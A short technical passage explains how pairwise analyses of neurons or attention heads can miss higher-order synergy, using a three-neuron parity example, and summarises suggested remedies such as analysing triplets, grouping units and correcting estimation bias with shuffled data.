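An analysis of pairs can miss synergy among larger groups of neurons. Suppose three neurons are each on half the time, independently, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are on. No single neuron or pair gives any information about the output, but all three together determine it. Testing every pair would therefore reveal no synergy. Riedl and Rosas accordingly describe the ranking of attention heads as a measure of how much pairwise synergy each head takes part in.

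For larger systems, they suggest analysing many small subsets, such as triplets, or calculating a single number for the balance between redundancy and synergy. That number can be close to zero when both are absent or when both are large. They also suggest combining units into a few functional groups and applying the full decomposition to those. For feed-forward neurons, this would require knowing beforehand which neurons belong together. Estimates from limited data tend to overstate mutual information, which inflates synergy, so they recommend comparing the results with suitably shuffled data.
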